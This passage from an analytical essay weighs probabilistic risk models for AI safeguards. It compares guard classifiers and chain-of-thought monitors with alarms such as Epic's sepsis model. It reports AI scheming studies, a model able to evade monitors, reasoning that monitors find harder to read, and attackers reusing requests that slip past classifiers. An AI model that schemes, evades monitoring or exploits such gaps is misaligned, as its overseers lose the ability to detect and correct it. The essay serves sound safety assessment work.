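1. choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack;
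2. break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds and the damage done;
3. estimate all of these without AI;
4. choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to indicate how capable an LLM is;
5. ask experts how the estimates would change if attackers had an LLM that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty;
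6. combine the estimates by simulation.

In the fifth step, an expert might consider a criminal group with full access to an LLM that can only just complete a certain coding task, and estimate the chance that the group could develop a particular kind of malware. The expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the probability that the true value lies between the two limits. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. They do this for about five levels of difficulty per input, and one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

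The analysts fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1, to each expert's answers about a probability, so the simulation can't draw an impossible value. In each run, the simulation picks one expert at random and draws every input from that expert's distributions. If an expert is pessimistic about everything, that pessimism carries through to the result instead of cancelling out. This avoids one cause of the false precision in the bowtie model, although it doesn't help if all the experts are wrong in the same direction.

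In this method, experts account for safeguards when they estimate an attacker's chance of success, rather than giving each safeguard its own PFD. In one published example, a ransomware attack on a small business, the attacker must at one step get malicious code to run on the company's computers. The analysts put the chance of success at that step at 50%, with a range from 20% to 90%. They based this partly on the share of companies with antivirus and detection software, how easy antivirus is to evade, and the chance that too few staff are monitoring alarms to respond in time. They warn that the source material is weak.

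That 50% is a summary parameter because it covers all of the company's defences at that step as well as the attacker's skill. The method is therefore an example of the second position, which puts a single number inside a detailed model. An analyst can use the method to find the step where attackers most often fail, but can't extract the PFD of the antivirus software from the 50%. If the company buys better antivirus software, the experts have to estimate the whole step again.

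The LLM developer's own safeguards are even harder to find. If the experts imagine criminals with full access to the model, they assume that no classifier blocks the requests. Their estimate then describes the risk without the classifier, so an analyst needs another source to work out how much the classifier reduces that risk.

The method also makes no allowance for unknown causes. If an attacker can get in either by phishing, with a 30% chance of success, or through a software flaw, with a 20% chance, and the two are independent, the overall chance is

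1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.44.

Analysts can add a "leak" term for routes they have not listed. With these illustrative figures, a leak of 0.1 would raise the result to about 0.50. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the term is important but set it to zero for simplicity. This has the same effect as setting PU to zero in Everett and Dezfuli's formula, so the estimate is too low if attackers have other ways in.

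### A test of the experts' judgement

Murray and colleagues tested their review process by altering three of the 12 probabilities in the ransomware scenario, along with the reasons given for them. They asked a cybersecurity expert to review the scenario and warned him that some values might be false.

| Attack step | Original best guess | Altered best guess | Expert's comment on the altered value |
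|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the company's files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

The expert objected to all three altered values, and each time his view was closer to the original. This is some evidence that a specialist can spot a badly wrong number. However, the test involved one expert, who knew some of the values might be false. The published record covers only the altered steps, so readers can't tell how readily he objected to the nine genuine ones. He also thought 85% only "a little" high when the original was 50%, which suggests he would miss smaller errors.

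The test also gives a reason to break an attack into steps, because a reviewer who saw only the product of the three values would have had much less to object to. Two of the changes raised the product and the third lowered it, so they partly offset each other, and the product went from 0.32 to 0.19.

Because experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues also ask an LLM to play five cybersecurity specialists, and they average its answers. For LLMs with known scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, the estimates based on one benchmark came within 3.6 percentage points of those based on the other. This shows that the simulated experts are consistent, but not that they are right. In an earlier comparison, they agreed closely with only one of two groups of human experts.

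A better check would compare the model's predictions with what happens. For example, one scenario predicts that ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise substantially once LLMs can solve nearly all of a particular benchmark. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice. If the increase doesn't appear, something in the model is wrong, although the experts' estimates of any one safeguard could still be right.

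### Giving safeguards their own place in the model

A Bayesian network can treat safeguards separately. It is a diagram of events in which arrows show which events affect the chances of others. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe a proposal, which some of them had published earlier that year, to use such a network to judge whether an AI-enabled cyberattack would cross a limit on acceptable risk. The network includes defences as separate events, so an analyst could change the estimate for one defence and see how the total risk changes.

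Giving each safeguard its own place in the diagram requires more estimates. Each event needs a table with its probability for every combination of the events that affect it. If three yes-or-no events affect it, the table has eight rows, and if ten do, it has 1,024. There are few data to fill these tables, so most of the numbers would again come from experts. The evidence for a safeguard's number could be the same whether the safeguard has its own place in the diagram or is part of a 50% estimate, although it may look better understood in the diagram.

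### Bands in place of probabilities

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, think such estimates require more precision than anyone can provide. They argue that without historical data, analysts should place likelihood and severity in bands that each cover about a factor of ten, rather than look for an exact probability. They also want analysts to cover a broad range of dangers, even if the analysis of each is less detailed.

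Analysts work through a list of an AI system's abilities, its specialist knowledge and the tools it can access, and ask how each could lead to harm. They consider one ability at a time, imagining it at the highest level the system could plausibly reach while holding everything else constant. They must write down the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. Reference tables help different analysts put similar risks in the same band.

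As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the suggested formula for likelihood is

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

The result goes into a matrix with ten risk levels. The formula has no separate factor for safeguards. A classifier that blocks dangerous requests would lower the second or third factor, and the analyst has to judge by how much. Suppose the capability certainly exists, the probability that someone misuses it is 0.1, and the probability that the misuse causes harm is 0.01. The likelihood is then 0.001. Halving the classifier's PFD would at most halve this likelihood, which may not move the scenario into another band.

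The bands have an advantage over the bowtie model's PFDs because they don't imply that anyone can distinguish 0.45 from 0.5. But even a wide band is wrong if the error is larger than the band. LOPA analysts also round to a factor of ten, and they still gave relief valves too much credit until they counted the closed isolation valves.

Like supporters of the third position, Wisakanto and colleagues ask for documented evidence about the particular system. They also say that provable assurances would be the most dependable. But when proof is missing, they too use a summary number as an estimate, though a deliberately rough one.

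### How much detail the data can support

Jackson and colleagues report that participants in a 2026 workshop of 22 experts were sceptical that detailed models of AI risk are worth building. Evidence on many AI risks is sparse and biased, so an elaborate model may give a false sense of accuracy and produce results that depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. A simpler model with rough inputs may then be more stable and easier to interpret. Participants hoped that combining several weak sources of evidence would at least give the right order of magnitude.

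A large model also has more possible relationships between its inputs. With n inputs, there are n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs that might be related, so five inputs have ten pairs and ten inputs have 45. Most models assume that the inputs are independent. The left side of the bowtie model has 23 inputs and therefore 253 pairs, and the analysts assume that none of these pairs are related.

Murray and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the workshop paper, argue that smaller steps are easier to estimate, can be matched to particular benchmarks and show where a defence would help most, but that every list of steps leaves some possibilities out. An expert asked whether a state's hackers would get into a network can draw on everything they know about such attacks, including methods missing from the list. If several experts estimate narrow steps separately, each may imagine a different attack, and the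 combined result may not describe any real one. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step when choosing its parts would introduce more error than a single overall estimate. This usually happens when there are records of how often the step succeeds but not of how it succeeds.

That is a good reason to use a summary number, but only where such records exist. An expert who has seen hundreds of break-ins may know how often they succeed without being able to explain why. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems trying to escape human control, so an analyst making a single overall estimate of a safeguard against escape has no such knowledge to use. A single estimate takes less work than estimating the parts separately and combining them, but it may be no more accurate.

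The participants' doubts about detail fit the DIGMAP results, in which larger models did no better than small ones. But even a simple model of AI risk would depend, as the DIGMAP models did, on a judgement about which parts can fail together.

Many participants favoured building several models and comparing them over searching for the best one. If models with different assumptions give similar results, confidence in those results should rise. Where the results differ, analysts can look for the assumption responsible. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but the same answer on which of two defences would help more, which could be enough for someone deciding what to fund.

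Weather forecasters and epidemiologists already combine models in this way, using Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to the models that have predicted best. Analysts cannot weight these AI risk models by past success because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. Agreement between models is also less reassuring if they share inputs. The DIGMAP models agreed largely because their builders had first settled the data and the most important assumption. Several AI risk models that took their PFDs from the same expert survey would probably agree too.

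Many current models also cover only a selection of scenarios, so Jackson and colleagues think their totals may be lower bounds on the risk. This makes the models more suitable for comparing defences than for showing that a system is safe. Participants thought that the strength of evidence needed depends on how a model is used.

### Integrity levels for AI

Better models would not give AI developers an agreed target for their safeguards. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) suggest research into an equivalent of safety integrity levels (SILs) for advanced AI. They acknowledge long-standing reservations about SILs but think shared standards could make developers' safety processes clearer.

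They see a possible starting point in the levels that developers already use, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Unlike a SIL, which sets a range for a safeguard's PFD, a capability level describes what an AI model can do and is matched with a level of protection. A developer can learn from it that the model is dangerous enough to need, for example, a classifier that blocks questions about weapons, but not how often the classifier may fail.

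To define reliability levels for AI safeguards, a standards body would have to set ranges for the probability of failure on demand (PFD) and decide what evidence a developer needs for each range. The second task is harder. Engineers disagree about how much reliability good development practices guarantee even for conventional software, and for frontier AI, Feakins and colleagues count the lack of established standards among the biggest challenges. A level that required tests on the particular classifier would be a target backed by evidence. If developers could claim the level by following a list of practices, it would become another standard value, which is defensible only with data that show what those practices achieve.

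Feakins and colleagues propose no PFDs. They expect many quantitative methods to struggle with the uncertainty of advanced AI, and they are mainly interested in safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety. Their suggestion about SILs could lead towards the first position, but the rest of their paper is closer to the third.

### What regulators ask for and what developers publish

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on companies that sign it to model and estimate the systemic risks of their most advanced systems, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code asks for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and there is no consensus on what they are. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, also find a lack of agreement across the field and warn that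 some emerging practices may undermine established risk management. A company could therefore present expert estimates, bands or a bowtie model as state of the art, and a regulator would have no agreed standard for rejecting any of them.

California's SB 53 is more specific about harm. It requires developers of the most advanced models to define and assess thresholds for risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish their assessments. The law specifies the size of the accident but not how reliable a safeguard has to be. To calculate a required PFD, as for the trip on Beedle's vessel, engineers also need a tolerable frequency for the accident.

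Developers' safety frameworks mostly describe risk in words. They set thresholds for what a model can do and assign protective measures to each, but Murray and colleagues point out that a capability is only a source of risk. Some frameworks use a threshold of "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to build a biological weapon. Jackson and colleagues agree that this identifies the right concern but find it too vague to enforce consistently. Two assessors with the same test results could disagree about whether the uplift was meaningful.

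Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also included safety cases in their frameworks. Safety cases put the third position into practice, since the developer has to support its claims with evidence about its own system. Feakins and colleagues find that the vast majority of safety-case studies for advanced AI use qualitative arguments, without probabilities. They criticize many of the studies for covering only the decision to release a model and neglecting how the developer built it and will monitor it later. One published template attaches evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

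Some researchers have tried to assign probabilities to the claims in a safety case, but small doubts accumulate. If a case rests on ten independent claims and an assessor is 99% confident in each, the assessor's confidence that all ten are true is only about 90% (0.99¹⁰). The assessor also needs a basis for each 99%, just as for the PFDs that these probabilities are meant to replace.

Developers do sometimes publish measurements. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. A training method called deliberative alignment reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. This figure comes from tests of a particular method on actual models, unlike the 0.45 for alignment techniques in the bowtie model. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer may accept the remaining scheming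 as residual risk. To enter the reduction in an event tree, an analyst would have to assume that the method works as well in use as in the tests.

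## Whether a value can be carried over to a classifier or monitor

An analyst who applies a test result or table value to a safeguard in service assumes that the safeguard resembles those that supplied the data, faces similar demands, and doesn't change afterwards. Relief valves come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions. Most share a simple design, the demand is always too much pressure, and a valve usually deteriorates slowly enough for regular tests to track it. Even so, the standard value of 0.01 was too optimistic for valves behind ordinary isolation valves. Classifiers and monitors are far easier to test than valves, but they fit the assumptions much less well.

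### Guard models of different kinds

Classifiers that protect large language models are usually called "guard models", but the term covers several kinds of device. *UniGuard* (2026) introduces one and compares it with several others, including Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which label users' requests and a model's answers, AgentDoG, which classifies the record of an agent's actions, and PolicyGuard and DynaGuard, which check for breaches of a policy. Some of these models use their own sets of labels, which the researchers had to convert to "safe" and "unsafe" before they could compare scores. A miss by AgentDoG and a miss by Llama Guard are failures at different tasks, so a single table entry for "guard model" would have no clear meaning.

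Guard models can also differ greatly on the same test. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares their accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public collections with their accuracy on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B scored highest on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, at 6.5 points. Sampling error with 145 prompts is about 8 points, so chance can't explain Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop. Accuracy may include false alarms as well as misses, so these figures are not PFDs. But an analyst who used one model's figure for the other could be badly wrong, and could not have known this from the public scores.

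### Easy and hard demands

The public prompts in that comparison were openly harmful and easy to recognise. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a classifier misses 2% of easy dangerous requests and 82% of hard ones. If h is the share of hard requests among the dangerous ones, then

PFD = (1 − h) × 0.02 + h × 0.82 = 0.02 + 0.8h.

| Share of hard requests | PFD |
|---|---|
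| None | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.42 |
| All | 0.82 |

The classifier is the same in every row. A test set with 10% hard requests gives a false-negative rate of 10%, which equals the PFD only if 10% of the dangerous requests in use are also hard. A larger test set doesn't correct for a difference in the mix. With 10,000 dangerous requests, the sampling error is about 0.6 percentage points, but a change in the mix from 10% to 50% hard would add 32 points to the false-negative rate.

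Chemical engineers have a version of this problem, since a relief valve is less reliable in acid than in clean gas. But nobody directs the acid at the valves most likely to stick, whereas people who want something that a classifier blocks can choose what they ask and how they ask it. Those who find a way past the safeguard can reuse the method and share it, so h may be close to 1 for them.

An average over all users can hide this. Suppose that nine tenths of the dangerous requests come from casual users, who send only easy ones, and a tenth from determined groups, who send only hard ones. The PFD over all dangerous requests is 0.10, but an event tree that begins with "a determined group seeks help with a weapon" should use 0.82, the classifier's failure rate against that group. If the people who could do the most harm are also the best at finding hard requests, the average PFD will understate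 the risk even when the tests match the overall mix of requests perfectly.

The mix can also change without hostile intent, for example when a company starts selling its product in another country or connects it to new tools.

### The Epic sepsis alarm

The best-documented case of a learned alarm performing worse than advertised is a hospital model that predicts sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which supplies medical-records software to many US hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. The model is a logistic regression, which combines entries in the patient's record using weights fitted to past patients.

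Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. At the study's alert threshold, the alarm missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a PFD of 0.67, although it fired for 18% of all patients.

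The two groups counted different events as demands. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise and had little clinical meaning. A hospital that relied on Epic's figure would have been using a measure of how well the model recognises patients whom doctors have already begun to treat.

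Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They kept the alert threshold fixed and changed only which predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Share of sepsis patients flagged | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 0.21 |
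| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 0.62 |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 0.80 |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids or a relevant blood test before the patient met the formal criteria. Once such an order is in the record, the case is easy, because the model can use the order as a sign that the doctor suspects sepsis. The alarm did no better than chance on the hard cases, which nobody had noticed yet. Part of the decline may instead come from the record holding less information early in a stay, but the PFD for a hospital that wants early warning is 0.80 either way.

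The Epic sepsis model's performance depends on the patients as well as on timing. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient visits, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that in two county emergency departments in Houston, the model flagged 41% of sepsis patients at some point in their stay but only 15% within the six-hour window that Epic recommends. They suspect that their patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black and poorer than average, differed from the ones Epic had used to build the model.

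The alarm's PFD varied between 0.21 and 0.85 in these hospitals only because the patients, the timing and the definition of sepsis changed, and nobody was trying to fool it. A classifier that guards an AI model has all of these problems and an adversary as well.

### New languages, new topics and disputed labels

Studies of safety classifiers mostly use test sets, so they can't show what happens in service, but some deliberately vary the demands. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports an exercise in which people judged models' responses in many languages. Safeguards in other languages were usually only slightly weaker than in English. The difference depended on the type of harm, and protection was best against intellectual property violations and worst against deliberate attempts to get round the rules.

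A small average difference can hide a large failure in one area. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) gave prompts for misinformation to ShieldGemma-27B, a guard model. The model appears to have flagged 6% of them in English, between 2% and 5% in six other languages, and none in Igbo. Its PFD for this kind of request would therefore be at least 0.94 in every language tested. Its developers may not have trained it to catch misinformation. If so, this would not be a fair test of the model, but the result would still be a reason for caution about using its score for a different purpose.

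There is also evidence of good transfer. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) left some risk topics out of a classifier's training and then tested the classifier on them. It stayed accurate on nearly all of these topics, and the only notable drop was on copyright violations, where accuracy fell to 62.2%. The paper concludes that the classifier had learned general signs of an unsafe request. However, all the prompts came from a single dataset, so the new topics may have resembled the old ones in style. The drop on copyright would also have been hard to predict, because the multilingual exercise found the strongest protection in intellectual property.

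*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on an open multilingual classifier, states that tests in English cannot certify that what a classifier has learned will hold in other languages. The developers therefore also track its performance on an outside set of about 29,000 prompts and answers in 17 languages. Even within English, the measured miss rate depends on how the test set is labeled. The smallest version of the classifier missed 9.5% of unsafe cases with the original labels and 3.1% with cleaned labels.

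The classifier did not improve between those two figures. People who label requests disagree or make mistakes about which ones are dangerous, and labeling a harmless request unsafe can make a correct decision look like a miss. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* finds that the performance of another hospital model also varied substantially with the definition of sepsis. On a valve test stand, it is usually clear whether the valve opened. An analyst who borrows a classifier's false-negative rate also adopts the definition of failure behind it. If that definition shifts the rate by several percentage points, the test cannot support a PFD of 0.001.

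### Updates to the safeguard and to the model it watches

Epic replaced its sepsis model in 2022. Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision rules that correct one another's errors, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported from its own three sites. It fell by at most 0.03 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Version 1's AUC on the same patients was between 0.65 and 0.84.

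So a developer's figure can carry over, at least when the developer has dealt with the earlier faults and each hospital has tuned the model to its own patients. But a PFD, unlike an AUC, also depends on where the hospital sets the threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the threshold had to be 14 at Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, with no change in its AUC.

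The detection rate also depends on the patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run of the untuned version 2 in three Boston-area hospitals with a threshold of 25. The model flagged 62% of sepsis patients overall, 67% of those over 69 and 35% of those under 34. The 35% is uncertain because the younger group had only 54 cases, but a hospital with mostly young patients should not rely on the overall figure.

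According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still had version 1. A table entry for "the Epic sepsis alarm" would cover two designs and, since hospitals can tune version 2, dozens of variants. Guard models can change much faster. For a given mix of requests, a classifier's PFD stays the same until somebody updates the classifier, and may then rise or fall sharply. For systems that keep learning while they run, Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, thinks engineers need to map the changes after every round of learning.

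A monitor can get worse even if it stays the same, because the model it monitors may change. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. When OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model card reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its chain of thought compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The system card, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour.

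OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, but notes that this finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also reports no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It describes Astra as less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

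That last point concerns how often demands arise, and a lower demand rate could offset a higher PFD. Suppose the invented classifier is used as a monitor, and misbehaviour that leaves little trace in the chain of thought counts as a hard case. If a new model raises the share of hard cases from 10% to 50%, the monitor's PFD rises from 0.10 to 0.42. The new model would then have to misbehave less than a quarter as often to keep the number of undetected violations the same. OpenAI's statements give the direction of both changes, but an analyst would need their sizes to know whether the risk went up or down.

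Models' reasoning may keep getting harder to read. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes information repeatedly through the same layers, alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design further, until people can no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Without such a standard, a PFD for a chain-of-thought monitor applies only to the models it was measured on.

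### The edge of the safeguard

A classifier's false-negative rate covers only requests that reach the classifier while it is running. In 2026, Anthropic and Meta attributed breaches during tests partly to misconfiguration. The false-negative rate leaves out such causes, just as the valve's own failure rate left out the closed isolation valve.

Suppose that a classifier misses 2% of the dangerous requests it reads, and that 3% of dangerous requests never reach it because somebody set up a server wrongly. Then

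PFD = 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02 = 0.049.

Halving the classifier's own error rate would reduce this only to 0.040. The 3% would also probably rise if an attacker found the unguarded route, because they could send everything through it.

The sepsis alarm has a measured gap of this kind. Version 2 gives no reliable prediction in a patient's first hour unless the laboratory has returned a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before it could give one. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. With the threshold set to catch 60% of the remaining cases, the alarm's PFD appears to be 0.40 at both. If the excluded patients count as missed, it is 0.58 at Michigan and 0.46 at Emory. Doctors may have recognised sepsis in many of the excluded patients without the alarm, but the alarm did not help them. The number of such patients depends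 mainly on how quickly a hospital draws and tests blood.

Alert settings can also lower a model's measured performance. Hospitals often mute an alarm for some hours after staff dismiss it, to spare them repeated warnings. Tuttle and colleagues first judged each of version 2's predictions separately, which gave an average AUC of 0.62. The AUC fell to 0.53 when they simulated muting for eight hours after every alert, with the model's calculations unchanged. They think early false alarms had muted later alarms that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

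An operator can include these failures by testing the whole path, from the user's request to the person who reads the alarm, rather than the classifier alone. The result then applies only to that installation, so a second company that bought the same classifier might still not know what share of its own requests bypass it.

### Data that valves never had

People who defend numerical estimates for classifiers can reply that most of these problems come from using old or borrowed data, and that fresh data are easy to collect. A test stand takes one valve at a time, but a classifier handling one request a second can complete the 30,000 demands needed to support a PFD of 0.0001 in a little over eight hours. Its developer can repeat the test after every update and record every request in service. Valiaveedu suggests that engineers may learn more from performance data collected on this scale than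 from reliability analysis of the physical components.

He also proposes a way to handle changing demands. Engineers divide the inputs into ranges and estimate a failure probability for each, using a Beta distribution to express the uncertainty. In his example the input is a temperature, and the ranges are 70 to 72 degrees, 72 to 75, and anything higher. For the invented classifier, the operator would store the failure rates of 0.02 for easy requests and 0.82 for hard ones, and watch the share of hard requests in the logs. If that share rises from 10% to 20%, the operator can calculate that the PFD has risen to 0.18 without running a new test. The operator can carry over the failure rate for each kind of request, which is more stable than the overall rate.

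The method needs categories that engineers can recognise in advance. They can assign a temperature to a range by measuring it, but people often learn which requests are hard only after the classifier has missed them. The table has no row for a new kind of hard request, which may look like an ordinary harmless one in the logs.

Logs also show alarms but not misses. To find misses, somebody has to examine requests that the classifier let through. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier misses a tenth of those, reviewers would have to read about three million requests to find 30 misses. A second model could read them faster, but its own miss rate would be unknown. Test sets avoid this work because the testers know which cases are dangerous, but the testers also choose the mix of cases.

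Winther and Fredriksen doubt that testing can provide much assurance for AI in critical roles, but the calculations they cite concern far lower failure rates than most safeguards need. For a classifier with a claimed PFD of 0.1, the number of tests required is manageable, and the only difficulty is finding test demands that match those in use.

Their proposal to keep safety outside the AI also works when the AI changes. In one of their designs, a monitor checks the plant's condition rather than the AI's workings, and returns control to the older, proven system if the plant leaves set bounds. The AI can therefore keep learning without invalidating the safety analysis. This suits a process with measurable limits, but such limits are much harder to state for a conversation, where the harm depends on what a reader later does with the text.

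Continuous testing can also look for faults in the systems around the classifier. OpenAI describes work to have its own models continuously test the boundaries of its research environment with simulated attacks, and says it has kept many Astra workloads paused until they meet stricter security requirements. Such tests could catch a misconfigured server within hours, while a yearly audit might not find it for months. But they can catch only the faults that the simulated attacks exercise, and they give a PFD only for those attacks on that date.

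Even when the data are available, people may not use them. Michigan's hospitals scored patients with the Epic model from 2018, and the records needed to check it were in the same computer system, but the independent validation did not appear until 2021. Epic released the replacement in 2022, and three years later more than 100 organisations were still running the original.

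## Whether several AI safeguards fail independently

Developers often put several safeguards around one AI system: a classifier that checks users' requests, another that checks the model's answers, and perhaps a monitor that checks its reasoning. If each has a probability of failure on demand of 0.1, multiplying gives 0.01 for two safeguards and 0.001 for three. Multiplying is correct only if a demand that defeats one safeguard is no more likely than any other demand to defeat the next.

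The assumption that failures are independent is sometimes reasonable for hardware, because separate parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that the assumption does not carry over directly to design faults in software. Trained classifiers resemble software in this respect, and two of them may share a weakness even if different companies built them.

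### A shared fraction of failures

The beta-factor model is the simplest correction. It splits a safeguard's PFD, Q, into a part βQ that disables every safeguard in the group at once and a part (1 − β)Q that disables it alone. The probability that all n safeguards fail together is then about

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)^n.

| Safeguards, each with a PFD of 0.1 | Independent | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
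| Two | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.053 |
| Three | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.050 |
| Four | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.050 |

Even if only a tenth of failures are shared, the probability that three safeguards all fail is about eleven times the product of their individual failure probabilities. A fourth safeguard barely lowers it, because extra safeguards cannot bring it below βQ, the probability of a shared failure.

A common-cause failure needs both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that exposes several components to it. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao et al., 2022) gives the example of a developer who puts the same defect into several redundant controllers. A maintenance procedure that shuts down half of the controllers could weaken this coupling, since the defect could then disable only those still running.

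β is often a generic value too. Nuclear analysts estimate such factors from industry databases, which Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches*, describe as sparse and slow to reflect new equipment. New reactor designs have little or no operating record at all. For a pair of emergency diesel generators, the current industry figure for a closely related factor, the share of failure events that disable both, is 0.0138. Bui and colleagues simulated a single part, an oil-line coupling that cracks from vibration, and got 0.0023. Most of the uncertainty in their figure came from how often mechanics repair the coupling badly, and much less from the physics of the crack.

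Analysts without data can score a system's defences against shared failures. One method multiplies 19 scores between 0 and 1 to get β. Shorthill and colleagues point out that one good score of 0.1 can offset 18 bad scores of 0.99, giving a β of only 0.083. Another method adds the scores and scales the total so that β stays between 0.001 and 0.3, in line with published values for hardware. Shorthill and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.999 for software because redundant units usually run the same program. The β for two AI safeguards could be almost anywhere in that range.

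### Cases that are hard for every safeguard

Safeguards can also fail together without sharing a fault, as Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically in 1985 for programs written by separate teams. Yang (2026) summarizes their result in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, explaining that independently developed programs can fail together just because some cases are harder than others.

Take the invented classifier that misses 2% of easy dangerous requests and 82% of hard ones, with 10% of them hard, so that its PFD is 0.10. Add a second classifier with the same miss rates, and suppose that the two make independent errors on requests of each kind. The probability that both miss is

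0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.068.

A third classifier of the same kind reduces this only to 0.055. Even ten of them would miss 1.4% of dangerous requests, more than the 1% that two independent classifiers with a PFD of 0.1 each would miss.

This happens because the first classifier stops nearly all the easy requests. Of the requests that get past it, 82% are hard, so the second classifier receives a much harder mix and misses 68% of them. An analyst who enters 0.1 for the second classifier is using its PFD for a mix of requests that it never receives.

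The same result has a general form. Let θ be the chance that a classifier misses a particular request. Its PFD is the average of θ over all dangerous requests, and for two classifiers of the same sort

P(both miss) = PFD² + variance of θ.

In the example, the variance is 0.0576, nearly six times the 0.01 that multiplication gives. Because a variance cannot be negative, multiplication gives the lowest possible joint failure rate for two such classifiers, and it is correct only if every request is equally hard.

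A beta factor fitted to two classifiers may not work for three. In this example, β would have to be about 0.66 to give the correct joint failure probability for two classifiers, but the model would then predict 0.067 for three, when the correct value is 0.055.

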